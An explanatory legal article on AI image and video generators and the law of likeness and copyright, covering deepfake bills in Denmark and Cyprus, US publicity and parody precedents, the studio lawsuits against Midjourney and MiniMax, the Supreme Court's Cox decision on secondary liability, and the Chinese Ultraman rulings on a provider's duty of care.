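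EPRS expected the Danish rules to take effect in July 2026, but culture minister Zenia Stampe did not introduce the current bill until 8 October. She hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Cyprus has already adopted copyright provisions on deepfakes, which Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* discusses.

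The replica laws cover only realistic imitations of a person's face or voice, so they exclude the painted car, the catchphrase and the robot in a wig from the old cases. But several of them are broader than those cases because they also apply outside advertising. Under these tests, a realistic picture of an actor is judged by whether people can identify him in it, regardless of whether the prompt contained his name.

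### Parody, fiction and news

A right to control every recognisable picture would let politicians suppress cartoons of themselves, so courts and legislatures have made exceptions. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), California's Supreme Court asked whether an artist had transformed a celebrity's likeness into something new or had mainly reproduced it. Saderup had sold T-shirts with a skilful charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. He lost because the drawing's value came mostly from their fame.

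Two years later the same court ruled against the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, who had sued over a comic book with villains called Johnny and Edgar Autumn. The villains had the brothers' long white hair but were half worm. The claim required that readers could recognize the brothers, and they could, but the court considered the characters transformed and therefore protected as free speech.

In 2013 the Ninth Circuit applied the test to a college football video game. Electronic Arts had left out the players' names but copied their jersey numbers, heights, weights, hair and home states, and Sam Keller, a former quarterback, sued. The court rejected the company's free-speech defence because the game showed him doing what he was famous for, in a realistic version of the same setting. The defence would be weak for the same reason if a generated clip showed an actor in his usual kind of role.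 It would be stronger for a grotesque caricature of him as a worm, even if the prompt described his face just as precisely.

Advertisers get less protection. Samsung argued that its robot was a parody, but the *White* majority thought the ad's main message was to buy video recorders. Kozinski considered this a poor reason to deny protection to a joke. In 1996 the Tenth Circuit also expressly disagreed with the result in *White* when it sided with a company that sold trading cards making fun of baseball players. Protection for a recognisable joke in a commercial product therefore depends partly on where the case is heard.

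Films about real people have strong legal protection, even when made without permission. In 2018 a California appeals court dismissed the actress Olivia de Havilland's suit over *Feud*, a television drama in which another actress played her. California's publicity statute also exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. A newspaper can print a generated likeness to illustrate a report about deepfakes, but someone who presents an invented picture as a photograph of a real event is not clearly covered by the news exemption and may also face a defamation claim.

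Denmark's bill explicitly allows satire, parody and political or social criticism unless the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts. Someone turned a picture from her own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she told B.T. that it felt like a violation despite a satire label at the end. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the Cypriot law, a similar limit on parody should be read narrowly, so that political criticism loses protection only if it is materially misleading and the risk is serious and concrete.

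## The Midjourney lawsuits: whether the picture is an infringing copy

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a Los Angeles federal court on 11 June 2025. Midjourney sells subscriptions to an image generator, and the studios accuse it of copying their films to train the generator and supplying subscribers with copies of their characters. The suit was the first by a major Hollywood studio against a generative AI company, according to *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit on 4 September, and the court has since consolidated the two.

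Most of the studios' examples come from direct prompts, such as "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX". But Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) also includes a picture of Spider-Man that Midjourney allegedly made from the words "superhero fight scene". Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint* (2025) includes pictures of Superman, Batman and the Flash from "classic comic book superhero battle". Disney and Universal add several results from Gary Marcus and Reid Southen, whose early tests of Midjourney appear in the first section. These are some of the prompts without a character's name:

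| Prompt | Characters in the pictures | What the prompt specified |
|---|---|---|
| "Screencap" | Spider-Man, Loki, Elsa | A frame from a film or programme |
| "Superhero fight scene" | Spider-Man | A genre |
| "Classic comic book superhero battle" | Superman, Batman, the Flash | A genre and a medium |
| "Yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | The Minions | A colour, a style and two items of clothing |

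Only the Minions prompt describes a character. The other three ask for a kind of picture, and someone could easily type them without having any character in mind.

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. In its answer to the first suit, Midjourney (2025) repeatedly responded to named examples by saying it did not know whether a user had made the picture or typed the prompt. The studios chose their own examples and give no success rates. Their results are still easy to believe, because descriptions alone often produced famous characters when Wang and colleagues tested Midjourney.

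To win their claims over the pictures, the studios must show that copyright protects the character, that someone copied it, and that the picture is substantially similar to it. They must also show that Midjourney, and not only its users, is responsible for the copy.

### Is the character protectable?

The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the Los Angeles court, set out its test for characters in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015). Mark Towle built and sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile, and the court held that the car was itself a protected character. As Vallens summarises the test, a character must

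1. have physical as well as conceptual qualities,
2. have consistent traits that make it recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, and
3. be especially distinctive and contain some unique elements of expression.

Spider-Man, Superman, Batman and the Flash should pass the test easily. Warner Bros. Discovery describes Superman's blue bodysuit, red trunks, red boots, yellow belt, long red cape and shield with a red "S", along with his strength, speed and other life as Clark Kent. Midjourney concedes that Spider-Man has at least some of the traits Disney attributes to him, though it says it does not know who owns the copyrights. An anonymous muscular man in a cape would fail the third part of the test because he is a stock figure.

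The *Towle* court counted the Batmobile's well-known name among the things that made it distinctive. A name can therefore help an owner show that a character deserves protection.

A list of traits that shows a court how distinctive a character is would also make a good indirect prompt. The characters with the clearest legal protection are therefore probably among the easiest to produce from a description, as superheroes were in Sony AI's test.

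Vallens raises the possibility that generated pictures could weaken a character's copyright. If the owner or other people generate many inconsistent versions, the character might lose the stable traits that the test requires. This seems a real risk for an owner who publishes such versions. The argument is much weaker for a company like Midjourney, which would be relying on unauthorised copies to show that the original had lost its protection.

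### Copying and independent creation

A picture infringes a copyright only if it was copied from the protected work. If two artists independently draw the same figure, neither infringes the other's copyright. Copyright owners rarely have a witness to the copying, so courts usually infer it from evidence that the defendant had access to the work and from similarities that are unlikely to be coincidental.

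Access should not be hard to prove. Midjourney says it trained its models on billions of publicly available images with text descriptions, and that only a small fraction of these may contain frames from the studios' films and shows. Disney and Universal quote its founder, David Holz, as saying that the company "pulls off all the data it can". A collection assembled that way would almost certainly include images of Spider-Man.

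A vague prompt strengthens the inference of copying. The prompt "superhero fight scene" does not mention webbing, a spider emblem, white eyes or a red and blue costume. If all of these appear together in the picture, the model must have supplied them, and it most likely learned them in training. Disney and Universal similarly complain that the pictures include costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompts did not mention.

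When the description is long, the user supplies more of the detail, but this is seldom independent creation. A user who knows Spider-Man and describes his costume from memory is copying him in words, and the generator turns those words back into a picture. The independent creation defence would apply if the user had never encountered the character and the training data did not include it.

The two sides also describe image generation differently. The studios say Midjourney "accessed the data" about their works that its service stores. Midjourney replies that its model does not retrieve anything and synthesises each image from scratch. Both accounts are misleading. The generator doesn't look up a film frame, as the first section explained, but its weights hold enough information about Spider-Man's appearance to draw him again.

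The disagreement matters less than it seems for the finished picture, because copying from memory is still copying. In 1976 a federal judge found that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" by writing "My Sweet Lord", although the judge believed he had copied it subconsciously. Midjourney compares its training to the way people learn to draw by practising and absorbing patterns, but a person who learned from Marvel comics and then sold drawings of Spider-Man would also be copying.

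The disagreement matters more for the studios' separate claim that the trained model itself contains copies of their works. A court could reject that claim and still find that the pictures infringe.

### Substantial similarity

Courts in the Ninth Circuit compare works in two steps. Under the extrinsic test, they objectively compare only the parts that copyright protects. Under the intrinsic test, the jury then decides whether an ordinary audience would find the works similar in their overall impression. Neither test involves the prompt, so leaving the character's name out of it does not make the picture any less similar.

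Nobody owns many of the elements in a picture of a superhero battle, such as capes, masks, muscles and rooftops. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled against the owner of Superman on this ground in *Warner Bros. v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1983). The defendant's television series, *The Greatest American Hero*, was about a teacher who received a caped costume from aliens and flew so badly that he often crashed. The series deliberately reminded viewers of Superman, but the court held that its clumsy hero was not substantially similar to him.

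A recognisable reference is therefore not always an infringement. This matters for the lookalikes that generators make when a safeguard steers them away from a character, because detectors often flag these lookalikes anyway. The point is much less relevant to the pictures in these suits if the studios describe them accurately, since a figure with Superman's costume and emblem shares far more with him than a cape.

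The studios will probably need to litigate each alleged infringement separately, because outputs differ from one another and from the originals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted there, also argues that a generated picture may be only a draft, which the user might change before doing anything with it. But unfinished work can infringe too. In 1986 a federal court in Los Angeles allowed Disney to pursue a claim over storyboards and other preparatory material for an unfinished animated film.

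### James Bond in a Honda

*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. American Honda* (1995) is the closest precedent for an indirect prompt. The case concerned a Honda television commercial that never mentioned James Bond. It showed a helicopter chasing a well-dressed couple in a sports car. A villain with metal-encased arms jumped onto the car's roof. The driver flirted with his companion, released the detachable roof and sent the villain flying.

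MGM asked the federal court in Los Angeles to stop the commercial. The judge found that Bond was probably a protected character because his traits, including cold-bloodedness, sophistication, physical strength and skill with guns, had stayed consistent even though several actors had played him. The judge also found that the commercial resembled the Bond films in its characters, chase, dry humour, mood and pace. Both the Honda and Bond's car in *Goldfinger* had a detachable roof.

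Other action films contain helicopters, villains and attractive couples, and MGM owns none of these elements. Its claim depended on their combination, much as an indirect prompt depends on a combination of details.

Honda's advertising agency said it had drawn on other sources, including the film *Aliens*. But the project was at one point called "James Bob", which a member of the creative team understood as a play on Bond's name. After MGM complained, Honda replaced the couple's British accents with American ones and made the music less like the Bond theme. The judge still thought MGM was likely to win and ordered Honda to stop showing the commercial.

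The ruling shows that removing obvious references does not necessarily remove the infringement. However, it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge and does not bind the judge in the Midjourney case. The studios have an easier argument on similarity than MGM did. MGM had to show that an unnamed driver resembled James Bond, who has no fixed face or uniform, whereas Spider-Man has a costume that a court can compare directly.

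MGM could establish responsibility more easily than the plaintiffs suing Midjourney can, because people at the agency wrote the scene, cast the actors and approved the result. The person who typed "superhero fight scene" into Midjourney may not have been thinking of Spider-Man, and nobody at Midjourney saw the picture before the user did.

### Who made the copy?

Direct infringement does not require intent, but the defendant's own conduct must have caused the copy. Lawyers call this the volitional-conduct requirement, and the Ninth Circuit treats it as a question of causation, even though "volitional" suggests a deliberate choice.

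In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that when a cable company let customers record programmes on the company's computers, the customers made the recordings, because they chose a programme and gave the command. Midjourney makes a similar argument. It describes its service as "an instrument for user expression" that creates images only at users' direction, often after long experimentation.

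The argument is strongest for a direct prompt such as "Yoda with lightsaber", because the user has chosen the character, much as a cable customer chooses a programme. A user who types "superhero fight scene" has chosen only a genre. Running that prompt again might produce a different hero, and the user would not control which hero appeared either time.

Midjourney can point to a more helpful precedent for such prompts, *Fox Broadcasting v. Dish Network* (2014). The Ninth Circuit considered a video recorder that automatically saved all prime-time programmes on four networks once a customer switched the feature on. The customer did not pick individual programmes, and Dish decided which channels the feature covered and how long the recordings stayed available. The court still thought the customer, not Dish, had made the copies.

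But Dish's customers knew they would get the prime-time programmes of four networks. A Midjourney user who asks for a superhero battle has no such reason to expect Superman, since a new hero would fit the request just as well.

The studios call Midjourney a "virtual vending machine" and say it infringes directly because it selected the works its service stores and makes available. This argument fits the Ninth Circuit's case law, under which a company can infringe directly if it selects the material or instigates the copying, and does more than operate an automatic system. Justice Antonin Scalia drew a similar line in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), where he contrasted a copy shop, whose customers decide what to copy, with video-on-demand services, which "choose the content."

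Midjourney falls between the two. It chose its training collection and designed the model, but it did not choose Spider-Man the way a streaming service chooses a film. Holz said that the company takes all the data it can. His statement helps the studios prove access, but it is less helpful for proving selection, because a company that takes everything has not singled out any particular work.

A judge would probably be reluctant to find that neither the user nor Midjourney caused the picture of Spider-Man, because that would mean nobody made the copy. The generic prompts therefore strengthen the studios' direct claim against Midjourney. The studios also argue in the alternative that if subscribers are the direct infringers, Midjourney is secondarily liable for their infringement.

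### Fair use in training and in the pictures

Midjourney's main defence is fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. Midjourney argues that training extracts statistical information about visual concepts and is therefore transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose.

Midjourney cites two decisions from June 2025 about language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training "spectacularly" transformative, and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called it "highly transformative". Both companies won on training, but neither ruling is broad enough for Midjourney's defense. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Anthropic's model had given users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that the case would be different if it had.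 Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm, and he expected training without permission to be unlawful in many other circumstances.

A ruling that training is fair use would not settle whether selling a generated picture of Superman is fair use. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court judged a specific use of the work, not everything the defendant had done with it. Analysing millions of pictures to train a model and selling a new picture of Superman are different uses, with different effects on the market.

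The pictures could also weaken a developer's defence of training, because it is harder to argue that training served a new purpose if the model regularly produces copies of the works it learned from. Matthew Sag's case for output filters, discussed in the first section, rests partly on this connection.

Midjourney also argues that users may have lawful reasons to create pictures of known characters, including non-commercial fan art, experimentation, commentary and criticism. Some of these uses are probably fair. But a business that makes copies for money cannot always rely on its customers' purposes. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), the Sixth Circuit ruled against a copy shop that had sold packs of course readings. The shop had argued that the students' use would have been fair.

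The missing name creates a further difficulty for Midjourney. A user who names Superman may intend to joke about him or criticize him, but a user who asks for a "classic comic book superhero battle" and unexpectedly receives Superman is not commenting on him when Midjourney makes the picture. The user could still comment on him later, for instance by choosing the picture for an article about AI and copyright.

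### Notices and the studios' own use of AI

Midjourney says it cannot know whether a picture infringes until a copyright owner complains and explains how someone is using the picture. Its terms forbid users from infringing other people's rights. It also argues that the studios should have sent the web addresses of specific pictures under the notice procedure of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which shields many online services from liability for material their users post.

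DMCA takedown notices can remove pictures from Midjourney's public Explore page, but the next user to type "superhero fight scene" may get a new one. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government disagreed about whether the DMCA's protection covers Midjourney. Robert Rosenberg thinks it should not, because Midjourney creates the pictures, whereas YouTube does not create the videos its users upload.

Before they sued, Disney and Universal sent Midjourney letters of complaint that listed characters such as Spider-Man, Shrek and the Minions. They allege that Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter but sent nothing more, and that it never answered Universal. They also point out that Midjourney already blocks prompts for violence and nudity.

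Warner Bros. Discovery also alleges that Midjourney at first blocked users from animating many pictures of Warner's characters when it launched its video feature. In August 2025, Midjourney allegedly dropped this restriction and told users to expect "fewer blocked jobs". If that is true, Midjourney could recognise at least some protected characters without waiting for a notice. But recognising Batman would not be enough to determine whether a particular picture of him was fair use.

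Midjourney also accuses the studios of hypocrisy. It says that dozens of its subscribers have email addresses at Disney or Universal companies, and that visual-effects firms working for the studios use Midjourney. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports the company's argument that if the studios train AI on other people's works, this is evidence that the industry considers such training fair. The company also invokes "unclean hands", the principle that a court may refuse to help someone who has behaved improperly in the same matter.

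In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that the order covered only images and video meant for consumers. Midjourney asked the court to reconsider, arguing that a studio might train models for internal work such as storyboards. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had called Midjourney's requests a "fishing expedition".

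The studios' own use of AI may be relevant to whether training is fair use, but it has little bearing on whether a picture of Spider-Man infringes. A studio that uses an image generator for set designs does not give the provider permission to sell pictures of the studio's characters.

### A user who gets Spider-Man by accident

Someone who illustrates a party invitation with an image generated from the prompt "superhero fight scene" may infringe copyright without knowing it. Infringement requires no intent, so an honest mistake is not a defence.

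If Midjourney caused the copy, the user may not have infringed merely by typing the prompt, but publishing the picture, printing it on T-shirts or selling it would be the user's own act. Using the picture on a private invitation is unlikely to attract a lawsuit and is easier to defend as fair use than selling it on T-shirts.

Innocence can reduce the amount the user has to pay. A copyright owner who qualifies for statutory damages can claim them without proving a financial loss, and the court sets a sum for each work infringed:

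| Infringement | Statutory damages per work |
|---|---|
| Innocent | As little as $200 |
| Ordinary | $750 to $30,000 |
| Wilful | Up to $150,000 |

To qualify for the lowest sum, users must prove that they did not know they were infringing and had no reason to think they were. That would be difficult with Spider-Man, whom most people recognise, but easier with a minor character from a foreign cartoon.

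Courts generally give the plea no weight if the defendant had access to a published copy with a copyright notice. Appeals courts have applied this rule to people who downloaded music without a notice, because the CDs in shops had one. A generated picture also comes without a notice, but Marvel's comics and films carry one, so a court might reject the plea for the same reason.

Accidental users also cannot protect themselves by checking their prompts for names, since the prompt may contain nothing suspicious. They would have to recognise the character in the picture, and that is hardest with obscure characters, which offer the best chance of a reduction. Anyone who keeps selling the picture after the owner complains can no longer claim ignorance.

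### Where the case stands

On 29 September 2026 Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement on how Midjourney will hand over its training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney must copy into online storage, controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts, all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, along with captions and other accompanying data. A named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney has left nothing out, and the studios' lawyers can question that person.

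The data should show whether Midjourney trained on the studios' films. The captions could also help explain why generic prompts produce the studios' characters. If Spider-Man appears in a large share of the pictures with "superhero" in the caption, the experts will have direct evidence of a link between the word and the character, which He and colleagues could only infer from the behaviour of other models. But the public may learn only what the parties include in court filings.

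As of mid-October 2026, the court had not decided whether any of the pictures infringed or whether the training was fair use. Midjourney had also asked for judgment on one of the secondary-liability claims, relying on the Supreme Court's recent *Cox* decision, and Judge John Kronstadt had not yet ruled on that request.

Besides money, Disney and Universal want an order that would stop Midjourney from offering its service without copyright protections. Georgetown Law expects such an order to force at least a temporary shutdown. Singer says the studios only want to stop Midjourney from copying their films and shows, not to close its business.

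The effect of such an order would depend on which protections the court required. Disney and Universal propose rejecting prompts that request their characters and screening the finished images. Warner Bros. Discovery also proposes leaving its works out of training. Rejecting prompts would do little about a prompt like "superhero fight scene", because Midjourney could hardly refuse every request for a superhero.

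## When a provider is liable for what its users make

If a court decides that Midjourney's subscribers made the copies, the studios can still win by showing that Midjourney is responsible for what its subscribers did. US courts recognise two kinds of this secondary liability. A company is contributorily liable if it helps or encourages someone to infringe, and vicariously liable if it profited directly from infringement that it could have controlled. Both kinds require that someone else infringed. In March 2026 the Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove, and AI companies soon began to rely on the decision.

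### Cox v. Sony

Sony and other record labels sued Cox Communications, an internet provider whose subscribers were sharing songs illegally. The labels sent Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices in 2013 and 2014. Cox's policy gave subscribers thirteen strikes, starting with polite requests. Over those two years, it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

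All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider "induced the infringement or the provided service is tailored to that infringement". Inducement means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

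Thomas took both rules from earlier cases. In 1984 the Court ruled for Sony in a suit over its video recorder, because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) it ruled against two file-sharing companies that had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service. Their advertising income grew as people used the software more, and neither had tried to develop a filter. The Court treated the lack of filters as evidence of intent, but said in a footnote that this evidence alone would not have been enough.

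Law professor Tyler Ochoa criticises the *Cox* majority for discarding, with almost no discussion, a test that appeals courts had used for more than fifty years (*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Under that test, a company was liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Ninth Circuit's version covered online services that knew of specific infringing material and could have taken "simple measures" against it. The studios' letters to Midjourney, together with its existing filters for nudity and violence, would have made a strong case under that version, but the version's future is now doubtful. Twelve days after *Cox*, the Supreme Court vacated a Fifth Circuit decision that had used a similar test, and told the lower court to reconsider.

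Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have kept liability for aiding and abetting. In their view, a court can sometimes infer intent if a company knows that infringement is substantially certain to follow and goes ahead anyway. Cox did not know this because it could not tell who in a household, or which neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, had shared a song. The provider of an image generator knows much more, though this matters much less under the majority's rule. It receives the prompt, knows which account sent it and has the finished picture on its own computers.

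Ochoa also thinks the majority overlooked the difference between selling a product and running a service. Sony had no further contact with people who bought its video recorders, whereas a service provider deals with its customers continually. Midjourney differs even more from Sony, and also from Cox, because its own computers make the picture, while Cox only carried files that its subscribers already had. This is a good reason to treat Midjourney differently, but it mainly supports the claim that Midjourney infringes directly, and *Cox* did not address direct infringement.

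### Early rulings after Cox

AI companies have already benefited from the decision. In August 2026 a judge refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new theories of contributory infringement to their suits against Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The publisher Ziff Davis had already dropped its contributory claim.

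Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes two other companies that did less well. A photographer said Twitter did nothing after he sent it more than 100 notices about his pictures. A Los Angeles federal judge let his claims proceed, observing that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Authors suing NVIDIA focused on scripts that allegedly downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA argued that its software toolkit as a whole had many lawful uses, but the judge considered the scripts separately and found it plausible that they had none.

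The NVIDIA ruling could matter for image generators. A general model can draw landscapes, logos for new businesses and many other lawful things, so it is not tailored to infringement. But some platforms offer small add-ons that adapt a model to draw one character. A copyright owner could argue that a Spider-Man add-on is tailored to infringement even if the generator is not. The platform would reply that people can use the add-on for parody and other fair uses.

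Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. The Twitter ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Cox*, because ignoring a notice does not obviously encourage infringement.

### Disney v. MiniMax

In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the makers of Hailuo AI, a Chinese image and video generator. The defendants were Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology, which does business as MiniMax, and Nanonoble, a company in Singapore. The studios said they had asked MiniMax to stop. They also said it could have blocked their characters, since it already blocked violence and nudity.

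The clearest difference between this case and *Cox* is the advertising. MiniMax called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Disney Enterprises' complaint, *Disney v. Minimax* (2025), reproduces promotional posts with Spider-Man, Batman, the Minions, Shrek and many other characters. One Instagram video, labelled as a paid partnership, told viewers to open Hailuo and "just type what you want". It showed someone entering a prompt for Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park, then the finished clip, and ended with a call to download the app.

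The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that US courts had no jurisdiction over them and that the studios had not shown they owned copyright in the characters separately from the films. Nanonoble added that US copyright law did not reach training done abroad, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026). Nanonoble also relied on *Cox*, arguing that Hailuo was not tailored to infringement and that the studios had not plausibly alleged that users were encouraged to infringe.

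The defendants could also argue that the sample pictures and videos did not prove that any customer infringed, because the studios' own lawyers had generated them and a studio does not infringe its own copyright. Proof of infringement by users had also mattered in an earlier case. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic, while allowing them to try again. The publishers had alleged that unidentified users might get song lyrics from its chatbot, which the judge found insufficient to establish infringement by third parties.

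Judge Stanley Blumenfeld rejected the motions on 22 May 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* summarizes his reasoning. He found that an application to register "MiniMax" as a US trademark was enough for jurisdiction at this stage, and that the characters were distinctive enough for copyright. The lawyers' samples made it plausible that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". He also found that the advertising supported the contributory claim because it was an affirmative step to induce infringement. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement".

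The samples meet only part of the objection, because they show what Hailuo can do but not what customers asked it to do. The complaint also included Instagram videos by Hailuo subscribers, one with Spider-Man and another with Bart and Marge Simpson, so not all of the studios' evidence came from their own lawyers. Evidence of this kind will be harder to find for indirect prompts, because a finished clip of Spider-Man doesn't show whether its maker typed his name. Most of the published evidence about descriptions comes from researchers, journalists and lawyers who were testing the product. The provider's records of prompts would be much better evidence.

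Courts have long counted advertising against defendants. In 1911 the Supreme Court held a film company liable when theatres showed its unauthorised *Ben Hur*, because the company had promoted the film to them for that purpose. If the studios can prove their allegations, MiniMax's case is similar, because the advertisement showed customers what to type and what they would get.

But the prompt in that advertisement named both characters. The ruling therefore does little to settle whether a provider is responsible for pictures made from descriptions that don't name the characters, especially if the provider blocks names and never advertises with anyone else's characters.

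### Midjourney's motion

In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim without a trial. It argued that there was no evidence it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

The studios replied in August that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). They said that their complaints repeatedly alleged such intent and that the motion did not address vicarious liability (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026).

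Midjourney answered that the studios relied on unreasonable inferences and the conduct of third parties. It argued that none of this amounted to the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the Supreme Court requires (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)). The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors.

The studios can point to the MiniMax ruling from the same court, but one trial judge's decision does not bind another. The facts also differ. MiniMax allegedly posted the characters on its own social media accounts and paid someone to promote them. Midjourney's public Explore page shows pictures that its subscribers made, so Midjourney can argue that they result from other people's conduct. The studios can reply that Midjourney runs the page and benefits from what it displays.

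The plaintiffs' most useful allegation may be that Midjourney relaxed its video filter while telling users to expect "fewer blocked jobs". Relaxing a filter and announcing the change are specific acts, which *Cox* requires, whereas never building a filter is only a failure to act. But the announcement did not mention characters, and Midjourney could say that its filter had been blocking too many harmless requests, as Sora's users complained about Sora's filter.

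Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the studios can continue with their direct and vicarious claims. Dismissing the contributory claim early would therefore narrow the case without deciding who is liable when a user generates a picture of Superman.

### Control and profit

A provider can be vicariously liable even if it never expected the character to appear, because vicarious liability does not require intent or knowledge. The copyright owner must show that the provider had the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it.

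Control should be fairly easy to prove against a company that runs its own generator, because the company can refuse a prompt, change it, or discard the picture. In its 2001 Napster decision, the Ninth Circuit said a service could be vicariously liable for failing to use its ability to police its system. Napster could search only an index of file names, whereas an image provider can inspect the pictures themselves, though with the errors described in earlier sections. The developer of an open model has no such control once people have downloaded the model.

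Profit is harder to prove. Before *Cox* reached the Supreme Court, the Fourth Circuit had thrown out the labels' vicarious claim because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed, and the labels had not shown that anyone subscribed in order to infringe. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. Midjourney also charges for subscriptions, and Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) reports that the company denies profiting from the alleged infringement. The same article puts Midjourney's 2023 revenue at $200 million, but that total does not show how much came from people who wanted famous characters.

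The studios would need evidence that such characters attract subscribers. Advertisements could provide it, as could records of how often paying users ask for superheroes by name. Pictures showing a character the user did not intend would add little, since people do not subscribe to get unintended results. However, if the characters attract subscribers, a court might not separate the revenue according to how each user worded the prompt.

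### The Ultraman ruling in Guangzhou

Chinese courts have asked more directly what a provider should do to prevent infringing pictures. Their first decisions concerned the Japanese superhero Ultraman, whose owner had licensed the Chinese rights to the character exclusively to a Shanghai company. In late December 2023, the licensee found that a website, called Tab in the published accounts, generated pictures of Ultraman on request. The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the site on 8 February 2024. According to the summary published with a translation of the judgment (Guangzhou Internet Court, 2024), this was possibly the first ruling anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for infringement.

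Tab had not trained a model but sent its users' requests to another company's system, so it argued that China's rules for generative AI services did not apply to it. The court disagreed, because those rules also cover companies that offer such a service through someone else's software. But the court refused to order Tab to remove Ultraman from the training data, because Tab had no training data.

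By the time of the trial, Tab was filtering certain keywords. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* reports that other words related to Ultraman still produced substantially similar pictures. The court ordered Tab to take further technical measures to stop users from generating infringing pictures in the normal course of using the service.

According to HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies*, the court also expected users to still be free to enter Ultraman-related words, as long as the resulting pictures were not substantially similar to the protected works. The court thus judged compliance by the picture and treated the keyword filter as only a partial remedy. A longer blocklist would fail this standard because it would miss unlisted wordings and reject words that users should be able to type.

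The successful prompts may still have been close to direct ones. HFG writes that slight adjustments to the keywords were enough, which suggests nicknames, variant spellings or the names of particular Ultramen rather than descriptions of a silver and red giant. But the reasoning applies to descriptions too, since they lead to the same picture.

The order would be difficult to obey perfectly. Tab could not erase Ultraman from a model that belonged to another company, so it would have to rewrite prompts, check finished pictures or persuade its supplier to act. All the safeguards in the earlier sections make some errors in ordinary use. The court seems to have recognised the problem in general terms, because it warned against placing too heavy a burden on providers and spoke of a "reasonable and affordable duty of care".

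The Guangzhou court awarded the licensee 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, of the 300,000 it had sought. Mondaq's *Guangzhou Court Makes Landmark Decision on AIGC Copyright Infringement* reports that Tab argued its precautions showed good faith. The court still found Tab at fault because it had no complaint system, did not warn users to respect others' rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. A provider could correct all three failings without making its generator any less likely to draw Ultraman.

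### The duty of care in Hangzhou

The same licensee also sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, whose platform let users train and share LoRA models. A LoRA model is a small add-on that adjusts a generator, often to draw one subject reliably. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train LoRA models that other users could apply to their own prompts.

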